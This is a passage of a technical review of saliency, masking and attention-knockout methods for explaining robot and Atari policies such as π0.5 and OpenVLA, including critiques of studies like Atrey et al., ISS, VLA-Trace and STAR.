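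Two additional measurements make the result easier to interpret. The first is how far the action moves after each randomization step, since skip connections may leave both the action and the map almost unchanged. The second is the correlation between two SmoothGrad maps of the intact policy, computed from separate sets of noisy copies. If this correlation is 0.9 and drops to 0.1 once the head is random, the map clearly depends on the head, but a drop from 0.15 to 0.1 is uninformative. Following Yona and Greenfeld, the scenes should also contain several objects, with an instruction that selects one of them.

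The shuffled-label test also has a counterpart for robot policies, in which the analyst trains the policy on camera images paired with actions from other moments in the demonstrations. The test only works if the policy memorizes these wrong pairs. Otherwise, training with a squared error pushes it towards the same average action for every image, which is enough to make its saliency map dark. The extra training takes a lot of compute for a large VLA model but should be feasible for a small policy.

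Limited direct evidence suggests that the weight test also works for continuous outputs. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age in months from a skeletal X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so the method's failure does not depend on class scores. However, the example covers only guided backpropagation on one X-ray, not vanilla gradients or SmoothGrad.

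### Changing the game to test a claim

Even a saliency map that depends on the right weights can lead people to explain the behaviour wrongly. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how reinforcement learning researchers used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour. Of 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these 11 contained 46 such claims.

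| Type of map | Claims | Claims with an explanation of behaviour | Explanations tested by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring or masking patches | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Some claims were almost impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend specifying what is highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. For a robot, such a claim might be that the rim of a cup is bright in the saliency map because the policy uses the rim to locate the cup, so the hand should follow the rim. One could test this by moving the cup and measuring how the hand moves.

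Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own this way. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly, so every altered image is one the game could draw. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents aim for a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel was bright in the saliency maps. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter for shifts in one direction and fainter for shifts in the other, and mirroring the scene did not mirror the map. This refutes the claim that the agent recognizes tunnels in general, though it may still have learned to use a tunnel in the place where it usually made one.

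The next test used Amidar, a maze game in which saliency maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, often because it died early, but the score's brightness in the maps followed nearly the same course as in normal play. For gradient maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was 0.26 to 0.29 for the three alterations with a reported value.

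Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. The experiment also supports a more favourable reading, because the maps highlighted something the agent did use. The maps did not predict how much harm each alteration would do, but a gradient at a single image could hardly show how a different number would affect the rest of the game. The correlations are also hard to interpret because Atrey and colleagues set saliency to zero and held the reward constant after an agent died, which could by itself link the two.

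In the last test, enemies near the player seemed brighter in the heatmaps than distant ones, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its gradient saliency was weak, between −0.06 and −0.15 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, they reported slopes of exactly zero for all five. This suggests that the gradient saliency did not vary at all, so the result may reflect the measurement more than the agent. Even so, the weak correlation in ordinary play shows how easily an observer can see a pattern in a series of heatmaps. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, not to explain behaviour.

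### Objects in Pong

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* later combined maps and behaviour more systematically. It adds up the saliency on each object in a game and tracks the totals during training. Its main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which it compares with vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues. For 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong, relevance propagation assigned most of its total to the balls, paddles and scores, while the other three methods assigned more than 60 percent to the background. The relevance maps also looked less noisy, and the paper cites both results as support for using them.

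However, concentration on objects is not evidence of faithfulness. Pong has a plain background, so an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, would also assign almost everything to the objects and the walls. The figure of 60 percent is also weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because the objects are small. If they cover 3 percent of the screen, a map with 65 percent of its total on the background is still about 17 times as bright per pixel on the objects as on the background.

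The maps were also not fully comparable. All of them explain the network's last hidden layer, but relevance propagation weighted each unit by its relevance to the output and dropped the least relevant ones, while the gradient and SmoothGrad maps treated every unit equally. Some of the background saliency in the gradient and SmoothGrad maps may therefore come from features that the agent represents but does not use. Relevance also flows only through active units, and a blank background may activate few of them regardless of what the agent has learned.

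An experiment with object sizes in the same paper supports this concern. When the ball was twice as large, relevance propagation assigned it substantially more relevance even before training. An untrained network cannot have learned that the ball matters, so this difference comes from the image and the method. Changes during training are more informative because the paper computes its relevance totals on a fixed set of images, so any change in the totals must come from the weights.

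The stronger evidence is that relevance totals predicted which Breakout agents would fail when the bricks changed colour. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each move, ended up with about 60 percent of relevance on the bricks, compared with about 20 percent for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the bricks changed colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward during much of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score and the wall affected none of them.

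Gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. But SmoothGrad made the bricks look more important to A2C and PPO than the other methods did, even though these agents tolerated the new colours. The paper suggests that saliency from the ball or the score spread into the bricks and that averaging amplified it. Since SmoothGrad does not spread saliency between pixels, a likelier reason is that the agents respond differently to noisy bricks than to clean ones. A2C and PPO may also have used the shape of the wall but not its colour, which recolouring could not detect.

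In a version of Pong with two balls, trained agents mostly played the ball that had received more saliency, which was the same ball under all four methods. This supports the saliency maps, but the reward determined which ball was worth playing and so could have shaped both the maps and the behaviour.

### From discrete moves to continuous actions

Much of this also applies to robot policies. The randomization test needs only a differentiable score, and the warnings about edges, speckle and skip connections concern the network's layers, not its output. Atrey and colleagues' procedure becomes more precise with continuous actions. If someone moves a cup five centimetres to the left, a policy that tracks it should shift its target by the same distance, whereas a game agent can only choose the same move or a different one.

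The size of a gradient means something different for continuous actions, however. An Atari agent that always picks the highest-scoring move will not change its behaviour if a pixel raises the second-best score but leaves it below the best. In a robot policy, every change in a continuous action reaches the motors unless a later stage rounds it off. Occlusion tests also need a new measure. Binder and colleagues recorded how far a class score fell, but a forward displacement can rise or fall when the policy loses information, so the test should measure the distance between the old and new actions, in scaled units.

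A small distance between actions can still matter. One claim in Atrey and colleagues' survey came from van der Wal and colleagues, who studied a simulated racing car with continuous controls. Masking any part of the image barely changed the policy's output. They suggested that changing the brake value from 0 to 0.3 is a small numerical difference but can have substantial consequences on the track. A masking test on a robot should therefore report both how far the action moves and whether the task still succeeds.

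*Attention Trajectories* also includes a continuous-control task, in which a simulated arm with 26 muscle outputs presses one of four coloured buttons. If the buttons never move, the agent can learn their positions and find them from the arm's joint readings. Relevance propagation assigned more relevance to the image of the buttons in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group). Vanilla gradients gave a difference in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive. Because training took several days, the paper did not repeat the comparison with SmoothGrad or blur maps.

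The difference is consistent with the idea that moving buttons force an agent to look. But the agents with moving buttons scored far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for the others, so their maps may partly reflect a failure to master the task. Hiding the buttons from each trained agent and measuring the change in its 26 muscle outputs would have tested more directly whether the agent relied on seeing them.

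## Masking attended regions in a steering network and in π0.5

Hiding an attended region and measuring how much the action changes directly tests whether a policy uses that region. Kim and Canny (2017) did this in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* for a network that steers a car. The network takes images from a camera behind the windscreen and outputs one real number, the inverse of the turning radius, so the analyst doesn't have to choose an action score.

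### Attention blobs in a steering network

The network turns each image into a 10-by-20 grid of feature vectors. An attention layer multiplies each vector by its attention weight, and a recurrent network then computes the steering value. On test data from Comma.ai, a public driving dataset, the mean error was 2.52 degrees with the attention layer and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it.

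Kim and Canny expected some attended regions to have no effect on the steering, because the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and only the later layers determine what is there. To filter out such regions, they enlarged the attention map to the size of the image and sampled 500 random points from it, with more where attention was high. A clustering algorithm grouped nearby points into blobs and discarded isolated ones. It treated time as a third coordinate, so a blob could follow an object through successive frames. Kim and Canny then outlined each blob, set every pixel inside it to zero and ran the network again. If hiding the blob did not make the prediction worse, they removed it from the map.

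This removed 62 percent of the blobs on the Comma.ai data and 58 percent on highway recordings from a Hyundai research centre. These are percentages of blobs, not of attention weight, so the removed blobs may have held much less than half of the attention. They also depend on the threshold below which an effect counts as none, which Kim and Canny do not give.

Measuring prediction error can also miss an effect. Suppose the human driver went straight and the network predicted 2 degrees to the left. If hiding a blob changes the prediction to 2 degrees to the right, the error is still 2 degrees, although the output has moved by 4 degrees. Comparing the two predictions reveals this change.

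Hiding one blob at a time also fails when two regions carry the same information. If the network can follow the road from either the left or the right lane marking, hiding only one of them does not change the steering. The filter would then remove both markings, even though the car would leave the road if both were hidden.

### Random masks and the Interventional Significance Score

Hiding many regions at once can reveal such redundancy. Zhang and colleagues do this for π0.5 with their Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They divide the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and choose at random which cells to keep. A blurred copy of the image replaces the rest. They run the policy on the result and credit the squared change in the action to every hidden cell. After N masks, the score of cell i is

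Sᵢ = (1/(N(1 − p))) Σₖ (1 − mᵢₖ) ‖aₖ − a‖²,

where a is the original action, aₖ is the action under mask k, mᵢₖ is 1 if that mask keeps cell i and 0 if it hides it, and p is the probability of keeping a cell. Zhang and colleagues use N = 100 and p = 0.3, so a typical mask hides about 34 of the 49 cells. (One of their tables calls p the mask ratio, which would mean hiding about 15, but their algorithm and appendix treat it as the probability of keeping a cell.)

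They chose these settings because the settings changed the action least on average. This criterion is questionable because a mask that had no effect would do best.

In the lane-marking example, suppose each marking fills one cell and the squared action change is 1 if a mask hides both markings and 0 otherwise. A mask that hides one marking has a 70 percent chance of hiding the other, so each marking gets an expected score of 0.7. However, a cell that shows only sky scores 0.49, because 49 percent of the masks that hide it also hide both markings. If the action instead depends on a single cell, that cell scores 1 and every other cell scores 0.7. The important cell then has 2.9 percent of the map's total score, only slightly more than its 2.0 percent share of the image.

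An ISS map can therefore look diffuse even when the policy depends on one small region. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this floor does not affect the ranking of the cells, but any measure based on shares of the total requires subtracting the average squared change first. After that subtraction, the important cell in the last example scores 0.3 and the others score zero.

Computing the score for one moment takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long as a single run of the policy, which takes 0.079 seconds. Without running the masked images in batches, it would take at least 100 times as long. The score is too slow to compute during control, but manageable for analysing recorded episodes.

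### Background reliance and task success

Zhang and colleagues use the score to measure how much π0.5 relies on the background. A simulator labels each pixel as part of the robot, the task's objects and their supports, or a nuisance region such as a wall, a reflection or a distracting object. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the fraction of the map's highest-scoring tenth that falls on nuisance regions. The ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate across 41 simulated tasks, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. Policies that rely on the background may well fail more often, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

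The correlation is weaker evidence than its size implies. It is the strongest of five computed with different cut-offs, and the seeds add few independent observations because success on most tasks hardly varied between seeds. Average success was 59 percent on the 18 tasks in the policy's training data and 24 percent on the other 23, so the correlation could largely reflect a difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Object size could also contribute. A cell covers 2 percent of the image, so the score for a small object also falls on the background around it, and small objects may also be harder to handle.

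Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the map changes when the action does. In 1,000 episodes, they altered only the nuisance regions, by adding texture, warping the picture or blurring random patches. They correlated the change in the map with the change in the action. The correlations were highest for ISS, at 0.78 for added texture, 0.64 for warping and 0.72 for blurring. In the same order, they were 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for the length of the token vectors.

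ISS did best each time, but the comparison favours it. Its score is based on how actions change under random blurring, which is also one of the alterations. The attention weights came from the last layer of the vision encoder, which processes the image before the policy combines it with the instruction, so they do not show where the action tokens attend. Zhang and colleagues did not include a gradient map, so the experiment does not show whether masking explains π0.5 better than gradients.

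ISS also assumes that the policy has a single mode of action, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose again that a robot passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability. If the original and masked runs use independent sampling noise, they choose different sides half the time, and the average squared change is 2. It remains 2 even if the mask makes the robot pass on the right every time. Using the same noise for both runs avoids this, but the published algorithm does not specify whether to do so.

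### Masking and the Jacobian

For a small change d in the image, the squared action change follows from the Jacobian:

‖a(x + d) − a(x)‖² ≈ ‖Jd‖².

In ISS, d is the difference between the blurred and the original image in the hidden cells. If uᵢ is the part of Jd that comes from cell i, the action moves by the sum of uᵢ over the hidden cells, so the effects of different cells can cancel. Suppose blurring one cell moves the hand 3 millimetres forward, blurring a second moves it 1 millimetre back, and blurring any of the other 47 has no effect. With p = 0.3, the expected scores are 5.5 for the first cell, 3.1 for the second and 4.06 for each of the others, so the second cell ranks below all 47 cells that don't affect the action.

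More generally, if U is the sum of all uᵢ, the expected score of cell i minus the average squared change is

0.42 U · uᵢ − 0.12 ‖uᵢ‖².

A cell therefore scores well if its effect points the same way as the effect of blurring the whole image. Hiding one cell at a time gives ‖uᵢ‖² instead, which doesn't cancel. But this misses redundant cells such as the lane markings, so using both kinds of mask is sensible.

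Masking and the gradient can give different results for large changes, as in the earlier examples of the 20-millimetre reach and the ripple. If the cup in the reach example fades into the table, so that the evidence for it falls steadily from 3 to 0, the action stays the same for the first two thirds of the fade, and then the hand slows to a stop.

To find such disagreements, one can fade a region step by step and record the action each time. While the network behaves linearly, doubling the fade quadruples the squared change in the action. Once this relationship fails, the gradient no longer predicts the effect of masking. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing their random masks with a faster score based on the Jacobian. This would save most of the computation but would miss the cup in this example.

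### Attention knockouts in VLA-Trace

Another approach leaves the image unchanged and blocks the model's attention to it. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) combined these attention knockouts with attention maps and image edits, mainly on π0.5 and OpenVLA, a VLA model that generates actions piece by piece. They used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects.

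In the two-stage tasks of LIBERO-10, π0.5 placed 63 percent of its image attention on the robot and the task's objects, and OpenVLA placed 59 percent. The most attended patch was on the robot or one of these objects in 63 percent of steps for π0.5 and 96 percent for OpenVLA.

To test whether the policies used what they attended to, Shi and colleagues added a large negative number to chosen attention scores, so that the softmax gave those tokens a weight of zero. When they blocked attention from the action tokens to the image, π0.5's average success fell from 96.9 to 1.0 percent. Softmax redistributes the blocked weight over the other tokens, which could disturb the policy. But blocking the instruction tokens in the same way lowered success by only 1.3 points, so redistribution alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

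OpenVLA's success fell from 70.5 to 23.4 percent under the same image knockout, and to zero when the image was unavailable from the start. Its prompt tokens probably already contained image information, which the action tokens could still use. A map of attention from the action tokens to the image would not show this route.

A policy can collapse after a knockout even if it hasn't lost information it needed. On LIBERO-10, blocking the exchange between image and instruction tokens reduced π0.5's success from 93.5 percent to zero. When Shi and colleagues also prevented the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5 percent. Text tokens that lacked information from the image seem to have disrupted the action expert, which worked better without them. This did not happen on the other three sets of tasks.

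### The choice of fill

Shi and colleagues also used simulator labels to find regions of the image and hid them throughout each episode. They filled each region with the colour of its surroundings, with black or with a coarse mosaic. The table gives the drop in success rate in percentage points, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Hidden region | π0.5, surrounding colour | π0.5, black | π0.5, mosaic | OpenVLA, surrounding colour | OpenVLA, black | OpenVLA, mosaic |
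|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76.45 | 45.85 | 29.15 | 47.75 | 16.33 | 13.92 |
| Gripper | 52.90 | 6.70 | 12.45 | 52.33 | 8.67 | 34.50 |
| Robot without gripper | 6.95 | 4.85 | 2.50 | 46.50 | 47.83 | 39.58 |
| Background | – | 25.25 | 7.75 | – | 30.00 | 2.83 |

π0.5 seems to depend on the gripper's position or shape much more than on its colour and texture. Filling the gripper with black leaves its outline, so the policy can still see where it is, and the loss is 6.70 points. Filling it with the surrounding colour removes most of the outline too, and the loss rises to 52.90 points. Testing only the black fill would therefore understate how much π0.5 uses the gripper.

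The background results show the opposite danger. Blacking out the background lowers π0.5's performance by 25.25 points, while a mosaic lowers it by only 7.75. The difference could arise because the policy needs detail that the mosaic preserves, such as the layout of the table, or because a black room is far from anything in its training images. Any artificial fill, including the mean colour or a blur, may have a similar problem. Blurring also leaves a uniform white tabletop looking the same, so ISS gives it no effect of its own even if the policy would react to a different colour.

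Atrey and colleagues avoided artificial images in their Atari tests by changing the game's state. In a robot simulator, the analyst can similarly remove or repaint an object and render the scene again. With a real camera, the analyst can fill the masked region from a photograph of the same scene without the object. As a control, hiding an irrelevant region of the same size with the same fill shows how strongly the policy reacts to the alteration itself.

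Success rates reflect everything that happens after the first altered image, including small errors that may accumulate or that the robot may correct. Even without any intervention, π0.5 succeeded on 93.5 percent of LIBERO-10 trials in the knockout experiment but on 75 percent in the masking experiment, so losses in success rate can be compared within each experiment but not between the two.

### A second camera

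Hiding an object in one camera view may have no effect because another camera shows it. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, blacked out whole camera views of a public π0.5 policy. The policy succeeded in 100 percent of trials without the scene camera, which views the robot from outside, and in none without the wrist camera. A masking test on the scene image alone could therefore suggest that the policy uses no part of that image, even the parts that receive the most attention.

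Other policies also depend heavily on the wrist camera. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) reports that hiding it lowered the success rates of 49 policies by an average of 56.2 percentage points. Displacing the target by 10 centimetres in the wrist view lowered them by 33.3 points, so the policies used the position of objects in that view and didn't merely need an image from it.

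How much a camera matters also depends on the task. In an example from *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026), a toy lies in one of two bins whose walls hide it from both wrist cameras. Only the head camera shows which bin to reach into, so masking that view matters most at the start. The paper treats its maps of action sensitivity as a diagnostic aid, not a replacement for success rates.

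Huang and colleagues trained policies without the wrist camera to study the scene camera by itself, as did *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). This works for measuring robustness to a moved scene camera, but the result describes a policy that learned from the scene camera alone. To explain an existing policy with two cameras, one can hide the object in the scene view alone, in the wrist view alone, and in both. If the action changes only when the object is hidden in both, the views are redundant. Shi and colleagues hid the chosen region in every view where it was visible, so one camera could not make up for another.

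Per-view maps can hide these differences. Zhang and colleagues rank the pixels within each view, so even a camera that barely affects the action has a highest-scoring tenth. In their example of closing a jar, the ISS map for the wrist view lay mostly on the gripper and the jar, while the overhead map was diffuse. Reporting the total action change for each camera would show whether the diffuse map reflected a substantial effect on the action.

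A policy that succeeds with a blacked-out camera may still use that camera in normal operation. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) froze the scene camera of a released VLA policy on its first frame, so that it showed a realistic but outdated scene, and the success rate was 1.3 percent. Blocking all attention to the frozen image, both in the part of the model that processes the inputs and in the action expert, raised the success rate to 47.3 percent. Blocking it only in the action expert gave 4.0 percent, presumably because other tokens already contained the outdated information. Two other policies, trained separately, showed no comparable improvement.

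A policy can thus use a view that it could partly do without. For example, it might average two estimates of the cup's position, one from each camera, but rely on the wrist camera alone if the scene camera goes black. Blacking out the scene camera would then leave the action unchanged, although the gradient correctly shows that half of the estimate comes from that camera. Shifting the cup a few centimetres in the scene view alone would confirm this, since the action should shift by half that distance.

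## The STAR experiment on attention and gradients in π0.5

Zhao and colleagues measured attention, the response to masking, and pixel gradients in π0.5 with and without STAR, which changes how the policy computes its actions without retraining it. The weights and images stay the same, so the comparison shows how each measurement reacts to a known change inside the policy.

### Averaging updates across layers

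The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers. Layer k adds an update Δhₖ to the action's hidden state, the vector from which the network finally computes the action:

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Δhₖ.

To find out how strongly this vector depends on the object in the task, Zhao and colleagues filled the object's pixels with the mean colour of the image and measured the relative change in the vector at every layer. The change grew through the early and middle layers and shrank in the late ones. They concluded that the policy loses some of its information about the object just before it acts, and designed STAR to carry the earlier updates further. In the last six layers, STAR replaces each update with a running average,

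mₖ = βmₖ₋₁ + (1 − β)Δhₖ.

For π0.5, β varies between 0.25 and 0.55 depending on the arm's recent movement. It is higher while the hand moves steadily and lower when the hand turns or changes speed, because Zhao and colleagues wanted to interfere less during delicate manoeuvres.

Suppose masking the object changes the update of the last unaltered layer by 1.0 and the next two updates by 0.5 and 0.2. If β is 0.4 and the average starts from the unaltered layer's update, the two averaged updates change by 0.7 and 0.4. Together they add 1.1 to the response instead of 0.7, although neither layer has gathered anything new from the image. But the formula carries forward whatever the earlier layers were adding, including information about the background, because it doesn't refer to the object.

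### Attention share

Zhao and colleagues computed the object's attention share at each layer. With STAR, the share stayed close to its original value at every layer, and the attention maps at layers 13, 16 and 18 looked much the same as before.

Some of this agreement follows from the design. STAR doesn't alter the hidden state until layer 13 has computed its attention, so layer 13 must produce the same map in the first refinement step if the initial noise is the same. The later layers compare an altered action state with the image tokens, so their attention could have changed, but it hardly did.

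An attention map can therefore miss a change in how the policy uses an object. Attention weights show how much of each token a layer gathers, while STAR changes how much of the gathered information reaches the output. But Zhao and colleagues chose an intervention that acts after attention, so the experiment does not show how often such changes occur in ordinary training. Masking the object also affected the hidden state even without STAR, so the object is not an example of a region that is attended but unused.

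They also tried DTP, which corrects attention directly by deleting image tokens it identifies as distracting. DTP raised OpenVLA's average success from 30.3 to 34.3 percent on one set of simulated tasks. It did not help π0.5, the policy on which they took the three measurements, whose average success fell from 48.2 to 47.7 percent on a different set.

### The masking response and its controls

The masking response is

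‖h − h_masked‖/‖h‖,

measured at layer 18. STAR raised it from 0.056 to 0.087, an increase of 55 percent. To check that this was not a reaction to any damaged image, Zhao and colleagues masked the same number of pixels scattered at random, and a background rectangle of about the same area. They divided the response to the object mask by the larger of the two control responses. The ratio rose from 1.806 to 1.977.

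These numbers imply that the control response also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044, or by roughly 42 percent. Most of the proportional increase in the object response is therefore a stronger reaction to masking in general, and the ratio of object to control response rose by about 9 percent. The difference between the two responses is more favourable to STAR, growing from 0.025 to 0.043. The ratio is the fairer comparison if STAR amplifies all image information by a common factor, and the difference is fairer if STAR adds something for the object.

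STAR may shorten the hidden state, because updates that point in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged. The same absolute change would then be larger relative to the hidden state, which could explain some of the rise from 0.056 to 0.087. But a shorter hidden state can't explain the higher ratio, because the object response and the control response have the same denominator.

The controls match the area of the mask but not the size of the change in colour. A background rectangle may already be close to the mean colour of the image, so masking it would change the image less than masking a bright red mug. The hidden state also comes one step before the action, and a change in it matters only if it changes how the robot moves. Lee and colleagues used similar controls for their map of 3D coordinates but measured success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Success remained at 51.5 percent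 when they moved the mask to an irrelevant place and at 52.5 percent when they scattered the masked pixels, but fell when the mask covered the target object and the robot.

### The object's share of the gradient

For the gradient maps, Zhao and colleagues averaged all the actions in a chunk, projected the average onto its own direction and differentiated the result. As derived earlier, this score is the length of the average action, so pixels that change only the direction of the movement have zero gradient. The average also includes the later actions of the chunk, which the robot never executes. Zhao and colleagues then computed the object's gradient share from the resulting map.

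STAR raised the average share on all five splits of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the tasks of LIBERO-10 in five ways, and the share rose for most individual images. More of the gradient lay on the object with STAR, while the maps made without it were often faint there or spread over the robot and the background.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that STAR makes the action more sensitive to the object's pixels. The masking result makes this plausible, but a share alone can't establish it, because it can rise in several ways. The numbers in this table are invented:

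| Case | Gradient on the object | Gradient elsewhere | Object's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Stronger response to the object | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Weaker response to everything else | 2 | 5.4 | 27% |
| Weaker response to both | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |

In the last row, the action is half as sensitive to the object as before, even though the object's share of the gradient has risen. Reporting the total gradient magnitude next to the share would distinguish these cases. A drop in the robot's share would not necessarily be an improvement either, since a policy may need to see its gripper to line it up with the object.

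The gradients were also unsmoothed, so ripples in the action score may have lowered the object's share, as they did for the cup in the earlier 100-pixel example. Averaging updates across layers might reduce these ripples. The object's share would then rise even if the policy used the object as before, probably on every split, whether or not success improved. Comparing SmoothGrad maps with and without STAR would test this. If the difference in share disappeared as the number of noisy copies grew, the ripples would have caused it.

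### Gradient share and task success

The gradient share rose on every split, but success rose on only two. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent.

| What the split changes | Without STAR | With STAR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 92.8 | 92.6 | −0.2 |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 66.2 | 67.0 | +0.8 |
| Positions of objects | 9.2 | 7.2 | −2.0 |
| Target object, action or goal | 6.8 | 18.8 | +12.0 |
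| Background and lighting | 65.8 | 65.0 | −0.8 |
| Average | 48.2 | 50.1 | +1.9 |

Zhao and colleagues ran 500 episodes per split with STAR. If they ran as many without it, the standard error of each difference is between about 1.6 and 3 points, so the three declines could easily be due to chance, but the 12-point gain is too large for chance to explain. Without the split that gained 12 points, the average would have fallen from 58.5 to 58.0 percent.

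One possible reason for the gain is that π0.5 tends to repeat a trained task when the goal changes, and a stronger response to the object in front of it sometimes prevents this. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in OpenVLA, which carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training in 43 of 87 new combinations of actions and objects in a familiar kitchen scene.

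Success did not improve in the tests with changed object positions, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that a larger gradient share means better use of the object. A policy that relies more on an object's pixels should have an advantage when the object has moved. But a gradient share does not measure the direction or accuracy of the response. If a cup moves five centimetres to the left, one policy might shift its hand five centimetres to the left and another five to the right, and both could have the same gradient magnitude on the cup. The own-direction score makes this problem worse because it leaves out turns of the hand's path, which a displaced object requires.

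When a real robot arm had to put a pear in a bowl, successes rose from 17 to 19 out of 40 trials with STAR. The difference of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so the result provides little evidence about whether STAR helps.

The results for other policies are more encouraging. GR00T-N1.5, a VLA model from Nvidia, improved on all five splits, from 40.3 to 43.2 percent on average. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tabletop and drawer tasks, GR00T-N1.5 improved from 41.0 to 46.3 percent and OpenVLA from 30.3 to 36.0 percent. But Zhao and colleagues took their attention, masking and gradient measurements only on π0.5, so we don't know whether the gradient share also grew in these other policies.

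Their variants of STAR would allow a better test. On OpenVLA, averaging from the first layer onwards lowered success to 25.7 percent, and averaging without information about the arm's movement lowered it to 27.8, both below the unmodified policy's 30.3. If the gradient share rose in these variants too, it would be a poor predictor of success. If it rose only in the variants that helped, the case for using it would be considerably stronger. (Zhao and colleagues compared the variants on the same tasks that gave the 36.0 percent, so that figure is probably a little optimistic.)

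### Tracing visual information through the layers

*Look Before Acting* also reports that late layers depend less on task-relevant parts of the image. It examined OpenVLA, π0 and QwenVLA-OFT on 1,500 recorded robot trajectories. QwenVLA-OFT was built for the study and regresses its actions directly. An object detector located the robot arm, the manipulated object and the area where they interact.

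The first experiment applied Grad-CAM to the image tokens at each layer, with the predicted action as the output. In the shallower layers, the maps concentrated on the arm and the object. In deeper layers, they became diffuse and shifted to less relevant regions. The paper sometimes calls these maps attention, but they include the gradient of the action, so they aren't attention maps in the sense of the STAR experiment.

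The second experiment set the image tokens of the relevant regions to zero at one layer, then ran the remaining layers. In early layers, this greatly increased the squared error between the predicted and demonstrated actions. In the deepest layers, zeroing all the relevant tokens made little difference. The paper concludes that deep layers underuse visual information and that this makes the actions less reliable.

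The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion only in a limited sense. At any point in the network, image tokens can affect the action only through the remaining layers. Suppose ten layers each pass the same amount of information about a cup to the action tokens. Removing the cup's image tokens before the first layer removes all of that information, before the sixth layer half of it, and before the tenth layer only a tenth. The effect of masking falls steadily, even though every layer uses the cup equally and the final action depends on it completely. The gradient at the image tokens is likewise small when few layers remain, and rescaling each layer's map to full brightness can turn a weak gradient into a bright and diffuse map.

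Layer-by-layer attention knockouts suggest that this matters in practice. Shi and colleagues blocked the action tokens' attention to the image at different depths of π0.5. Blocking it at only the most sensitive layer cut success on LIBERO-10 to 4 percent, and they describe the policy as having a narrow visual bottleneck. If the action tokens get most of the visual information they need within a few layers, late attention or gradient maps could be diffuse because the tokens already hold the object's position.

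Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by masking the original image and following the action's hidden state, which includes everything gathered so far. But they divide the change in that state by its length, so their measure can fall even when the change grows. If masking changes the state by 4 units when its length is 40, the response is 10 percent. If a few layers later the change has grown to 5 units and the length to 90, the response is below 6 percent, although no information about the object has disappeared.

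*Look Before Acting* then tries to correct the problem by feeding features from a second vision model, DINOv3, into the last 16 layers of QwenVLA-OFT. Average success rose from 69 to 83 percent on ten simulated tasks and from 74.2 to 91.7 percent on four real ones. These substantial gains don't confirm the diagnosis, because the new policy also has a larger vision system and sees the scene at twice the resolution. In a more specific comparison on four tasks, adding DINOv3 features at the input raised success from 65.5 to 73 percent, while adding them to the deep layers raised it to 88 percent. But the difference may not be due to depth alone, because the deep version also combined features in a different way and deleted irrelevant tokens.

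Attention from the shallower layers was useful for deciding which tokens to delete. Choosing them by attention from the action tokens gave the 88 percent, compared with 65.5 percent when choosing them with DINOv3's summary of the whole image. So an attention map can help find relevant regions even if it is unreliable evidence of how much the final action depends on them.

### Monitoring attention to named objects

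Darwish and colleagues combine attention and gradients to stop a robot before it fails. Each time the policy predicts an action, they weight the policy's attention to each image patch by its influence on that action, similar to Grad-CAM. This reduces the weight of attention sinks but can still miss an object, such as the cup in the 20-millimetre reach.

Darwish and colleagues scale the weighted attention to sum to one, add it up over each object and track four shares over time: the objects named in the instruction, the most attended other object, all remaining objects, and the gripper. The monitor, OGAM, compares these shares with those from a successful run of the same task, stretching or compressing time so that a slow run can match a fast one. It stops the robot if the difference stays unusually large for three seconds. They set the threshold using only successful runs, aiming for a false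 stop in about 5 percent of them.

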